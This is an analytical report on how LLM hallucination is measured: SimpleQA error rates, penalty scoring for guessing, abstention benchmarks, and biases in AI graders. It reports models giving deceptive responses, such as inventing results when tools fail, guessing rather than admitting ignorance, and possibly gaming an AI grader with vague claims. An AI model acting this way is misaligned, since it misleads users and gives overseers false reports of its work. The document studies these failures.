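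### Well-documented topics and obscure ones

Fan and colleagues point out that LongFact's topics are mostly well documented on the web, and GPT-5 models' error rates fall to about 1% of claims even without browsing. Bang and colleagues still rated the benchmark "hard" in April 2025. In OpenAI's version four months later, four of the seven models had error rates below 2% on both LongFact sets without browsing. Rates this low make it hard to tell good models apart.

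FActScore includes more obscure subjects, and accuracy on it depends heavily on how well known the person is. In the 2023 study, ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became rarer in training text. PerplexityAI searched the web, but its score still fell by half. In OpenAI's more encouraging 2025 figures, browsing cut the share of claims o3 got wrong from 24.2% to 5.7% on FActScore and from 7.9% to 5.1% on LongFact-Objects, leaving the two rates almost the same.

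But even the obscure people in FActScore have Wikipedia pages. Fan and colleagues cite 2024 work by Zhao and colleagues that found higher hallucination rates for subjects without one. Fan and colleagues also asked models about works by little-known artists in local galleries and research papers with fewer than 50 citations. They asked the same questions about artworks and papers that don't exist. The models often declined to answer about the fabricated items but tended to guess about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that the training data contains enough about the real items to encourage a guess, but too little for the model to answer correctly.

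*PhantomBench* (2026) calls the link between rarity and hallucination well established. But it reports that models treat nonexistent concepts much as they treat rare ones, whereas Fan and colleagues found a clear gap between the two.

The link with rarity may not hold for every task. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested whether models could match medical terms to their codes in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of clinical concepts. The researchers estimated how common each concept was from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries. The correlation between frequency and hallucination was only −0.04, so models invented codes for common conditions almost as readily as for rare ones. This doesn't contradict the results for biographies, because frequency in hospital notes may be a poor guide to frequency in training data, and a code is an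 arbitrary number that a model can't work out from general knowledge of a disease. For questions about people, places and ideas, the evidence still suggests error rates on little-known subjects will be well above LongFact's 1%.

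## Short questions and three ways to count a wrong answer

GPT-5 Thinking got about 1% of its claims wrong on LongFact without web access, but it got 40% of the questions wrong on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short questions about obscure facts. Dividing the same wrong answers by different totals gives an error rate of 42% or 89%, and the choice of total can change which model looks better.

### How SimpleQA works

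*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 questions, each with one short answer that should never change. (This is a different team from the Wei and colleagues who built LongFact.) One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the answer is Michio Sugeno. A human annotator wrote each question and linked to a page that supports the answer. A second annotator answered it independently, and the team kept the question only if the two answers matched.

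The team made SimpleQA's questions hard on purpose. Annotators saw answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and had to write a new question if all four were right. A 40% error rate on SimpleQA therefore doesn't show how often a model errs in everyday use. Anthropic's Claude models also did badly, which suggests that the questions are hard for models in general.

A ChatGPT model grades the answers. It marks an answer correct if it fully contains the reference answer and doesn't contradict it, and incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with a hedge. It marks everything else, including "I don't know", as "not attempted". This is much easier than checking a biography because the grader is given the right answer. The team read 300 graded answers and disagreed with two of the grades.

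### One set of answers, three error rates

OpenAI published two figures for each of seven models, all tested without web access. "Accuracy" is the share of questions the model answered correctly, and "hallucination rate" is the share it answered wrongly. The model abstained on the rest.

There are three reasonable ways to turn these figures into an error rate:

- **Wrong answers over all questions.** This shows how often asking the model a question produces a false answer.
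- **Wrong answers over attempted questions**, meaning those it answered correctly or wrongly. This is the most useful rate for someone who already has an answer and wonders whether to trust it.
- **Wrong answers over misses**, where a miss is any question the model didn't answer correctly, whether it gave a wrong answer or declined. This shows how often a model that lacks the right answer gives a false one instead of admitting it. AA-Omniscience, an outside benchmark, uses this rate.

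| Model | Correct | Wrong, of all questions | Abstained | Wrong, of attempted | Wrong, of misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% | 89% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 51% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5 Thinking Mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Thinking Nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 74% | 35% |

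OpenAI rounded its figures to whole percentages, so the abstention rates could be off by a point, and o3 may have declined a few questions.

GPT-5 Thinking answered 40 of every 100 questions wrongly. It attempted 95, so 42% of its attempts were wrong. Of the 45 questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 89% and declined the rest. For o3, the three rates are 46%, 46% and 100%.

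OpenAI's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions. In a post on the research, Kalai and colleagues list the shares of correct answers, errors and abstentions for the two mini models, and the three add up to 100%. The rate is easy to misread because the system card describes SimpleQA as measuring accuracy "for attempted answers".

Each rate can mislead. A model that declines every question scores 0% over all questions, and one that answers only when it is certain does very well over attempts but is little use. The rate over misses ignores how much a model knows. A model that answers 99 out of 100 questions correctly and gets the last one wrong has a rate of 100%, while a model that knows nothing, answers half the questions wrongly and declines the rest has a rate of 50%.

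This is why GPT-5 Thinking Mini is hard to rank against the full GPT-5 Thinking. Mini gave wrong answers to a smaller share of all questions (26% against 40%), and to a much smaller share of the questions it didn't answer correctly (33% against 89%). But when it did give an answer, that answer was more likely to be wrong (54% against 42%), and it answered fewer than half as many questions correctly.

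The table also shows that GPT-5's improvement came mostly from declining to answer more often. GPT-5 Thinking gave six fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than o3, but only one more correct answer, and it declined five more questions. GPT-5 Main's error rate was five points lower than GPT-4o's, with two points from more correct answers and three from declining more often. GPT-5 Thinking Mini answered slightly fewer questions correctly than o4-mini, so its large drop in errors came entirely from declining.

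With 4,326 questions, chance could move each rate by about 1.5 points in either direction. The six-point drop in wrong answers from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking is therefore almost certainly real, but the one-point rise in correct answers may not be. On questions like these, the new models seem to have given few more correct answers than the old ones, but they declined to answer more often.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

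A leaderboard that ranked models by accuracy would put o4-mini just ahead of GPT-5 Thinking Mini, even though o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that most of the field's benchmarks have this flaw.

Binary scoring gives points only for correct answers, so even a guess at a stranger's birthday has a higher expected score than "I don't know". If two models have the same knowledge, one that always guesses when unsure will therefore score higher than one that abstains.

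Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined use binary scoring. The exception, WildBench, has an AI grader rate answers on a ten-point scale, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score below a fair answer containing hallucinations. They conclude that more hallucination tests won't help much, because a model that does well on those would still lose on the benchmarks that get the most attention. They want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks instead.

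Their proposal is based on exams that deduct points for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Each question would include a confidence threshold, t, and an instruction to answer only if the model is more confident than that. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points.

This penalty makes honesty the best strategy. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is:

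p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Multiplying by (1 − t), which is positive, leaves p − t. The expected score is therefore above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so answering is worthwhile only above the threshold. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, 75% means 3 points, and 90% means 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.) With a threshold of zero there is no penalty, and the rule becomes ordinary accuracy scoring.

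Wei and colleagues had already suggested penalties for wrong answers when they introduced SimpleQA, because they saw that guessing could raise their own summary measure, the F-score. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. On average, a guess raises the F-score when its chance of being right is more than about half the model's current score. A model with an F-score of 50% would thus gain, on average, from a guess it thought only 30% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues' main addition is to state the penalty in the question, so that the model can decide when to answer.

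### How a penalty changes the ranking

The table below applies the rule to OpenAI's published SimpleQA figures. Each score is the share of correct answers minus the penalty times the share of wrong ones.

| Model | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.55 | +0.15 | −0.65 | −3.05 |
| o3 | 0.54 | +0.08 | −0.84 | −3.60 |
| GPT-5 Main | 0.46 | −0.01 | −0.95 | −3.77 |
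| GPT-4o | 0.44 | −0.08 | −1.12 | −4.24 |
| GPT-5 Thinking Mini | 0.22 | −0.04 | −0.56 | −2.12 |
| o4-mini | 0.24 | −0.51 | −2.01 | −6.51 |
| GPT-5 Thinking Nano | 0.11 | −0.20 | −0.82 | −2.68 |

With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, GPT-5 Thinking scores +0.15 and its Mini version scores −0.04. With a penalty of 3, Mini scores higher, at −0.56 against −0.65. Their scores are equal at a penalty of about 2.4, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 70%. With a penalty of 9, even Nano, which answered only 11% of the questions correctly, scores higher than the full model.

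If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, Mini is therefore a better choice than the full GPT-5 Thinking on questions like these. Using neither without search is better still, because every model in the table scores below zero at that penalty, and a model that always declined would score zero.

This calculation is somewhat unfair to the models, since nobody had told them about a penalty. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of Kalai and colleagues' paper that appeared in Nature in 2026, reports a test in which the question states the scoring rule. In February 2026 the researchers ran GPT-5 through an API on all 4,326 questions. With no rule stated, it answered 49% correctly and would have scored 0.05 at a penalty of 1, which implies that it answered about 44% wrongly and declined about 7%. When the question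 stated the rule, its score rose to 0.18, so it did adjust to the penalty. But at penalties of 3 and 9, GPT-5 and the models from Google, xAI and Anthropic in the same experiment all scored below zero, which means they were overconfident and would have done better by never answering.

The 49% is lower than the 55% in the system card. The researchers used default settings, and OpenAI said in its launch post that it had evaluated its models at high reasoning effort, so the settings may explain some of the difference.

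The same experiment also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination. The model answers each question twice and declines if it judges that the two answers disagree. With no rule stated, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but its accuracy also fell, from 49% to 42%. When the questions included the rule, the same method improved GPT-5's score at every penalty. This is probably the best evidence for the paper's argument, because a developer who looked only at accuracy, the usual measure, would have rejected a change that removed two-thirds of the errors.

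The researchers also compared GPT-5-mini, the API's name for the smaller reasoning model, with o4-mini:

| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Always answer | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Always answer | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When both models had to answer, they were about equally accurate. The newer model had a far lower hallucination rate only because it declined to answer when it was uncertain. It seems to have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong. Assuming its other answers stayed the same, it got only about 9% of the declined questions right when it was made to guess.

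### Objections to the argument about guessing

Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing raises a model's expected score under binary scoring, but not that models keep hallucinating because developers pursue high scores. They accept in their post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". GPT-5 Thinking Mini doesn't fit the theory well, since OpenAI released it even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than its predecessor. Kalai and colleagues reply that developers use benchmark scores throughout development, to choose training data and methods as well as finished models, so a preference for guessing can enter at many points. That seems plausible, and one exception doesn't refute the claim that benchmarks encourage guessing, but it is hard to say how strongly they do.

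*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives some independent support to a related claim, that rewarding only correct answers in training teaches models to guess. It tested models on questions they should decline to answer. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. In a separate series of models, the loss of abstention was traced to the training stage that rewards answers a program can verify as correct.

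But Kirichenko and colleagues also think models can't reason properly about uncertainty, which is a more basic problem. Careful instructions made the models abstain more but didn't solve it. If this is right, better scoring won't be enough, because a model can't follow a 75% threshold without some idea of how likely it is to be right. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) offers a more hopeful picture, reporting that reasoning models recognize internally when a problem can't be solved but fail to say so. Wei and colleagues' results fall somewhere in between. When they asked models to state their confidence, higher confidence went with higher accuracy, but the models were consistently overconfident. GPT-5's negative scores under stated penalties are compatible with either explanation.

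Real users also rarely say how confident they want a model to be. Kalai and colleagues concede this in the Nature version, and agree that tests without stated penalties are closer to ordinary use. A model might learn to be careful when a question includes a penalty and keep guessing when it doesn't. They favor stating the penalty because a hidden one leaves developers to argue about how bad errors are, and no single model could be best for every possible penalty. Running both kinds of test would make sense.

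Sorting answers into correct, wrong and "I don't know" is also crude. A date that is off by a day counts the same as one that is off by a century, and "sometime in autumn" doesn't clearly fit any of the three categories. Under the theory, a whole biography counts as an error if it contains a single falsehood. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge these limits but argue that three categories are still better than two.

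The theory of how hallucinations arise in pretraining raises separate issues that don't affect the argument about scoring. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala has no notion of truth based on meaning, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The 2025 paper is less open to this objection because it takes as given which statements are valid and which are errors. It assumes that the training text contains no errors, but its authors expect the flaws in real text to raise error rates.

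Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and a month after GPT-5's release they recommended a kind of scoring that favored it. That is a reason to check the figures, though it doesn't weaken the mathematics. Researchers at Google, one of OpenAI's main competitors, have since produced their own figures.

### Mistakes in SimpleQA and a corrected version

Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's items have a faulty question or reference answer. They had a third annotator answer 1,000 of the questions, and the grader marked 56 of those answers wrong. The team attributed 15 of the 56 to grader errors and 13 to annotator errors, and found real problems with the question or reference answer in the other 28. Some questions are ambiguous, such as those about the distance between two cities that don't specify whether by road or by air. In other cases reputable sources disagree,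 for instance about when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve.

A correct answer can count as a hallucination if the reference answer is wrong, so the true error rates may be up to about three points lower. All the models answered the same questions, so these mistakes probably affect the differences between models less than the rates themselves.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found that the benchmark also contains many near-duplicates, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. These alone make up 2.7% of the questions, more than the gap in accuracy between GPT-5 Thinking and o3. The Google team cut the benchmark to 1,000 questions by removing those that shared a source or were too similar, balancing the topics and answer types, and fixing or dropping questions on which sources conflicted. They also removed questions whose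 source pages belonged to publishers that restrict AI companies' use of their content.

The new version of SimpleQA relaxed the grading of numbers too. The reference answer for the number of UN Volunteers serving in 2019 is 8,282, and the original grader marked 8,333 wrong. The new version accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. These corrections made the benchmark easier, but the team also favored questions that leading models got wrong, so average scores stayed about the same.

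On the corrected questions, without tools, GPT-5 answered 50.9% correctly and o3 51.6%. GPT-5 declined to answer 5.4% and o3 0.7%, so GPT-5 was wrong on 43.7% of all questions and o3 on 47.7%. Of the questions GPT-5 didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 89% and declined the rest, the same share as in OpenAI's test. The Google team thus found the same pattern as OpenAI, in which GPT-5 answered no more questions correctly than o3 but declined more often.

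Haas and colleagues ranked the models by F-score, which put Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first at 55.6, ahead of GPT-5 at 52.3. This ranking too depends on how one counts wrong answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 came seventh because it declined 64.5% of the questions, but with a penalty of 3 it would come first, scoring −0.30 to GPT-5's −0.80.

### What happens when the model can search

Web search makes SimpleQA much easier. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 Thinking can reach 95.1% accuracy with search, though they don't give a source for the figure. Haas and colleagues found that models with tools scored close to 100% on the corrected version of the test. If about 3% of the original questions are faulty, 95% is close to the highest score a model can get on them.

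This isn't surprising, since Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. The benchmark is useful for testing what a model can recall and whether it declines to answer when it can't. It is a poor guide to errors in ChatGPT, where search is on by default. Developers who call GPT-5 without search have more reason to worry about the 40%.

Search also doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that under binary scoring, a model whose search finds nothing still scores higher by making up an answer than by reporting that it found nothing.

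### The October 2025 update

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, to improve how it responds to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the updated model with the 15 August version on SimpleQA. Accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%.

Those are the same figures OpenAI had reported for GPT-4o at GPT-5's launch. Within two months, the default model had lost its small improvement over GPT-4o on this test. The change is slight, though probably too large to be chance alone, and OpenAI didn't comment on it. The update targeted a different area, where OpenAI reported large gains. A hallucination rate measured at launch may therefore not hold for long, even while the product keeps its name.

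### Tests in which the right response is to admit failure

Some questions have no right answer for a model to find, because the information it needs is missing. OpenAI ran several tests of this kind on GPT-5 Thinking and o3, and reported them under deception:

| Test | Measure | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CharXiv, with the images removed | Deceptive responses | 87% | 9% |
| Browsing with broken tools | Deceptive responses | 61% | 11% |
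| Coding tasks | Deceptive responses | 47% | 17% |
| AbstentionBench | Recall (higher is better) | 44% | 53% |

CharXiv is the benchmark of chart questions in the launch post, where OpenAI gave o3's rate more precisely as 86.7%. Without the chart, the only honest response is to say that there is no image. Likewise, when a browsing tool fails, the model should report the failure instead of inventing results.

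GPT-5 Thinking improved far more on these two tests than on SimpleQA, with reductions of about 90% and 82%. But OpenAI had trained the model on very similar situations, giving it partly or wholly impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. For some tasks, OpenAI disabled the tools or made them return error codes. For others, it removed important content from the user's request, such as an image. The results show that the training worked for the failures OpenAI had in mind, but they are weaker evidence that GPT-5 Thinking had become more honest about its limits in general.

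AbstentionBench tests that better because it covers a much wider range of situations. Kirichenko and colleagues assembled it from 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some leave out essential details. One question is how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, with no weight stated. The team also deleted the information needed to solve ordinary mathematics and science problems.

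Recall is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention broadly, so asking for the dog's weight or pointing out a false premise would count. GPT-5 Thinking's recall was 53%, so it still gave a definite answer to 47% of these questions. That is only about 16% lower than o3's rate of 56%.

Using o3 as the baseline may also make GPT-5 Thinking look better. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests of earlier models, GPT-4o was among the best at abstaining on average and generally did better than o1, a reasoning model that preceded o3. OpenAI gave no AbstentionBench result for GPT-4o or GPT-5 Main, so it isn't clear whether GPT-5 Thinking was better at abstaining than these models, which don't reason before answering. But reasoning doesn't always make models worse at abstaining. Fan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 declined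 obscure questions more often with reasoning than without it.

A model that declined every question would score 100% on recall, just as it would have a hallucination rate of 0% over all questions. AbstentionBench therefore also includes answerable questions, and Kirichenko and colleagues measured precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate. Precision was generally high for the models they tested. OpenAI published only recall for GPT-5 Thinking, so it is unclear whether the model also began to decline more questions it could have answered.

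## How reliable the AI grader is

OpenAI used an AI model to judge each claim when it measured all its error rates for long answers and ChatGPT conversations. It compared the grader from the ChatGPT test with human fact-checkers, and the two agreed on 75% of claims. They disagreed on the other 25%, which is more than five times GPT-5 Thinking's reported error rate of 4.5%, so the grader's mistakes could change that rate considerably.

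### Why developers use AI graders

Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates check ten answers to research questions by hand. The answers contained about 120 claims in total, and the work took around ten hours. The team's AI grader used about 11 cents' worth of web searches to check the same answers, plus the cost of running the model.

Four models answering 1,000 prompts would produce about 30,000 claims if their answers were as long as those in OpenAI's ChatGPT test. Checking those claims at the postgraduates' pace would take about 2,500 hours. Everyday questions are surely quicker to check than academic papers, but few developers would pay for that much human checking each time they update a model.

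### Where graders go wrong

If a grader fails to extract a false claim, that error isn't counted. Fan and colleagues' AI extractor missed none of the claims that the postgraduates found. It listed 128 claims, including seven valid ones that at least one of the postgraduates had overlooked, and only one that it should have left out. But OpenAI's fact-checkers judged only the claims that its grader had extracted, so their work couldn't show how many it missed.

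Graders also fail when their searches return too little evidence. SAFE, the grader that reads only search snippets, rejected a claim about rare particle decays because the snippets described the cited review article only in general terms. Fan and colleagues' grader, which can open full documents, accepted the claim. Too little evidence caused about half of the cases in which SAFE was wrong about a source's content and the other grader was right. OpenAI's limit of three searches per claim on LongFact and FActScore could lead to similar mistakes.

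Other disagreements come from ambiguity. Fan and colleagues' grader rejected a reference to a physics article because the page range ended at 644 instead of 645, while the human checkers accepted it. The two postgraduates also disagreed with each other about how closely a claim must follow its source. One wanted the same terminology, while the other accepted a source that clearly supported the idea. Neither standard is obviously wrong, so some disagreement would remain even with a perfect grader.

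### What the 75% agreement shows

OpenAI inspected the disagreements by hand and found that the grader "tends to correctly identify more factual errors than humans". OpenAI took this as a reason to trust the grader.

OpenAI's grader may well have caught errors that people missed, in which case 75% agreement understates its accuracy. A person checking dozens of claims gets tired and may accept something that sounds right, while a grader with web access can look up every date. In Fan and colleagues' study, the two humans sometimes disagreed because one had failed to check a detail such as a page number.

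But OpenAI didn't disclose how it chose the claims, and the 25% disagreement rate is hard to explain if they were a representative sample. Across all four models in the ChatGPT test, the grader marked about 10% of claims wrong. Even if people disputed every one of those verdicts, that would account for only 10 points of the disagreement. The other 15 points or more would have to come from claims that the grader accepted and people marked wrong. People would then have reported at least 50% more errors than the grader, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that the grader caught more.

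On a representative sample, 75% agreement would also be a poor result. If people judged 10% of the claims to be wrong, a grader that accepted every claim would agree with them 90% of the time.

More likely, OpenAI checked a sample with extra claims that the grader had marked wrong. Claims marked "unsure" could also explain some of the disagreement, if this grader had that option. Oversampling suspected errors makes sense when errors are rare, but it makes the overall agreement rate depend on the mix of claims. Suppose half the sample consisted of claims the grader had marked wrong, and all the disagreements were among them. People would then have rejected half of the grader's error reports. GPT-5 Thinking's true error rate would be closer to 2% than 4.5% if the people were right, but would still be 4.5% if the grader was right.

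The inspection was supposed to settle whether the grader or the human checkers were right, but OpenAI didn't report who carried it out, how many disagreements they examined, or whether they knew which verdict came from the grader. This matters because OpenAI's published instructions for its other factuality grader require reasons and links for each verdict. If the ChatGPT grader also gave these and the human checkers wrote only "correct", an inspector could easily side with the grader because its verdict was better argued. A blind inspection would have hidden the source of each verdict and presented the evidence in the same form.

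Even a blind inspection of disagreements between the grader and a human can't find errors that both missed. OpenAI also didn't report any check on how the grader separated major errors from minor ones, although the headline reductions of 45% and 80% depend on that distinction.

### How grading errors distort an error rate

Two numbers describe a grader that sorts claims into right and wrong. Sensitivity is the share of wrong claims that it marks wrong, and specificity is the share of correct claims that it accepts. The error rate it reports is then, on average:

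measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The first term is the errors it catches, and the second is its false alarms. Rearranging gives the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This correction comes from a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for AI graders and warn that some reported gains may be due to grading errors instead of better models. (They define sensitivity as the share of *correct* answers that a grader recognizes, so the two terms are the other way round in their paper.)

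The table applies the correction to the claim-level rates from the ChatGPT test, 4.5% for GPT-5 Thinking and 12.7% for o3. The grader's sensitivity and specificity are illustrative values, because OpenAI published neither.

| Assumed grader | True rate, GPT-5 Thinking | True rate, o3 | Real reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 4.5% | 12.7% | 65% |
| Catches 80% of errors, wrongly rejects 3% of correct claims | 1.9% | 12.6% | 85% |
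| Catches 60% of errors, no false alarms | 7.5% | 21.2% | 65% |
| Catches 60% of GPT-5 Thinking's errors and 80% of o3's, no false alarms | 7.5% | 15.9% | 53% |

In the second row, false alarms make up about two-thirds of the errors reported for GPT-5 Thinking, but only about a fifth of those reported for o3. False alarms distort the reported error rate more when a model makes few mistakes, so here they hide part of GPT-5 Thinking's improvement over o3. In the third row, the grader misses the same share of both models' errors, so the percentage reduction is right, but both models are much less reliable than they appear.

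More generally, and in OpenAI's favor, a grader that is better than chance and has the same error rates on both models can't exaggerate an improvement. The measured difference between the models' rates equals the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is never more than 1. False alarms also raise the newer model's low rate proportionally more, which makes the relative improvement look smaller.

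The fourth row shows that if the grader misses a larger share of GPT-5 Thinking's errors than of o3's, the published reduction of 65% is too large. This could happen even if the grader doesn't favor GPT-5 Thinking, since a stronger model's remaining mistakes may be subtler. GPT-5 Thinking also searched the web before answering, and the grader could miss a false statement copied from a bad web page if the grader finds the same page.

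*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example of AI graders ranking two models in the wrong order. Two graders judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the graders' raw scores put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, because both graders were much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. In mathematics, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the raw scores put Gemma about four points behind.

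The 8.2-point difference between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking is large enough that a reversal seems unlikely. If the two models were equally accurate and the grader raised no false alarms, it would have to catch almost three times as large a share of o3's errors as of GPT-5 Thinking's to produce OpenAI's figures. But a moderate distortion is quite possible, and the published figures can't rule it out. Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, with margins of error, but OpenAI gave one agreement figure for all its models combined.

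A grader's false alarms can't outnumber the errors it reports. For example, o3 marked 0.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims on LongFact-Concepts false, so it wrongly rejected at most 0.7% of them. Missed errors have no such limit, so if the LongFact rates are far from the truth, they are more likely to be too low than too high.

### Agreement between graders and people elsewhere

Fan and colleagues compared each AI grader with the consensus of their two human checkers. They measured agreement on whether a cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim.

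| Comparison | Does the source exist as cited? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One human against the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| Fan and colleagues' grader | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The AI graders agreed well with people on whether a source existed, but less well on whether it supported the claim, which requires careful reading. There were only about 120 claims, so a gap of three percentage points is about four claims, and the ranking of the three graders is uncertain.

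All these figures are higher than OpenAI's 75%, but this doesn't prove OpenAI's grader was worse. Each claim in this study came with a source to check, whereas ChatGPT answers often contain claims without one. The mix of right and wrong claims also affects agreement. In a second check, a human reviewed 100 of the grader's verdicts on legal claims and agreed with 86% of those about content. However, this reviewer was judging the grader's decisions instead of grading the claims independently.

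An AI grader's instructions can matter more than its capability. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) collected 900 answers to short factual questions from three small models. A human labeled each answer as hallucinated or not, and seven AI graders did the same under different versions of the instructions. The graders were told in one version to look for anything the reference answer didn't support, and in another to look only for contradictions and false specific claims.

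The difference shows up when an answer is correct but adds a true detail that isn't in the reference. With the first instructions, GPT-5.4 marked 144 of the 147 correct answers from one model as hallucinations. With the second, it made 40 such mistakes but missed 17 real hallucinations, up from none. Its agreement with the human rose from 0.02 to 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.7's agreement barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.71. Two humans working independently on a subset of the answers reached 0.81.

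The "unsure" option in OpenAI's instructions for LongFact and FActScore avoids the worst of this problem. OpenAI didn't publish the instructions for the ChatGPT grader, so it isn't clear whether that grader treated a lack of evidence as an error.

The newest or strongest model isn't necessarily the best grader. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) tested several models as graders for their *AA-Omniscience* benchmark and chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because it matched human grading better than GPT-5 and two other models did.

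### Whether graders favor related models

Self-preference is a further problem when a developer grades its models with another of its own models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested for it on programming problems, where running the code shows whether it works. GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly. But it was about 20 times as likely to mistakenly pass code that failed a test when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had.

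This could be partly because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot, so the researchers grouped the answers by how often all 12 graders judged them correctly. GPT-5 was still between 7 and 15 times as lenient toward its own code in all but the easiest of the four groups.

On HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five other models did. In another of the study's tests, using a panel instead of a single grader reduced self-preference but didn't remove it.

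In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI graders favor answers from other models in their own family. Models from four open families chose between pairs of answers, and none judged its own. Graders may prefer their own family's answers because those answers are better, so the researchers compared how graders from different families rated the *same* family's answers. All four families favored their own, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Much of this effect was associated with familiarity, as graders tended to prefer text they found easy to predict.

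In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. But the bias doesn't appear everywhere. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of graders being lenient toward models from their own families. In Pombal and colleagues' HealthBench results, GPT-5 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b each scored the other slightly lower than the panel did, after adjusting for each grader's overall strictness.

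Self-preference probably made GPT-5 Thinking's claimed improvement on long answers look smaller, because the baseline, o3, was also the grader and any leniency toward its own answers would have lowered its measured error rate. A general preference for OpenAI models could have lowered the measured error rates of both models. We can't tell how self-preference is likely to have affected the ChatGPT test, because OpenAI didn't name the grader.

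### Training a model against a grader

The risk is greater if a developer also uses the grader, or one like it, in training. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce answers that score well. If an AI grader supplies the scores, the model can raise them by making fewer false claims or by making claims that the grader is bad at refuting. It might become vaguer, for example, or favor details that three web searches can neither confirm nor contradict. The grader would then miss more of the new model's errors than of the old one's, as in the last row of the illustrative table.

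Training with an AI grader can reduce hallucinations. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen models with a grader that gave an answer 1 point if it found no contradiction with retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. Hallucination rates on long answers fell by 39.3%. The number of correct claims stayed nearly the same, so the drop didn't come simply from saying less. The grader used in training was a Qwen model, but OpenAI models measured the results, which makes it less likely that the gain came from exploiting the training grader's weaknesses.

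Chen and colleagues also tried a partial-credit reward, based on the share of claims that the grader accepted. This reduced hallucinations too, but the model's score on a test of general answer quality fell by 22.8%, compared with 1.4% for the all-or-nothing reward. In their case studies, they found that partial credit was more vulnerable to effects of style and to mistakes in finding or checking evidence.

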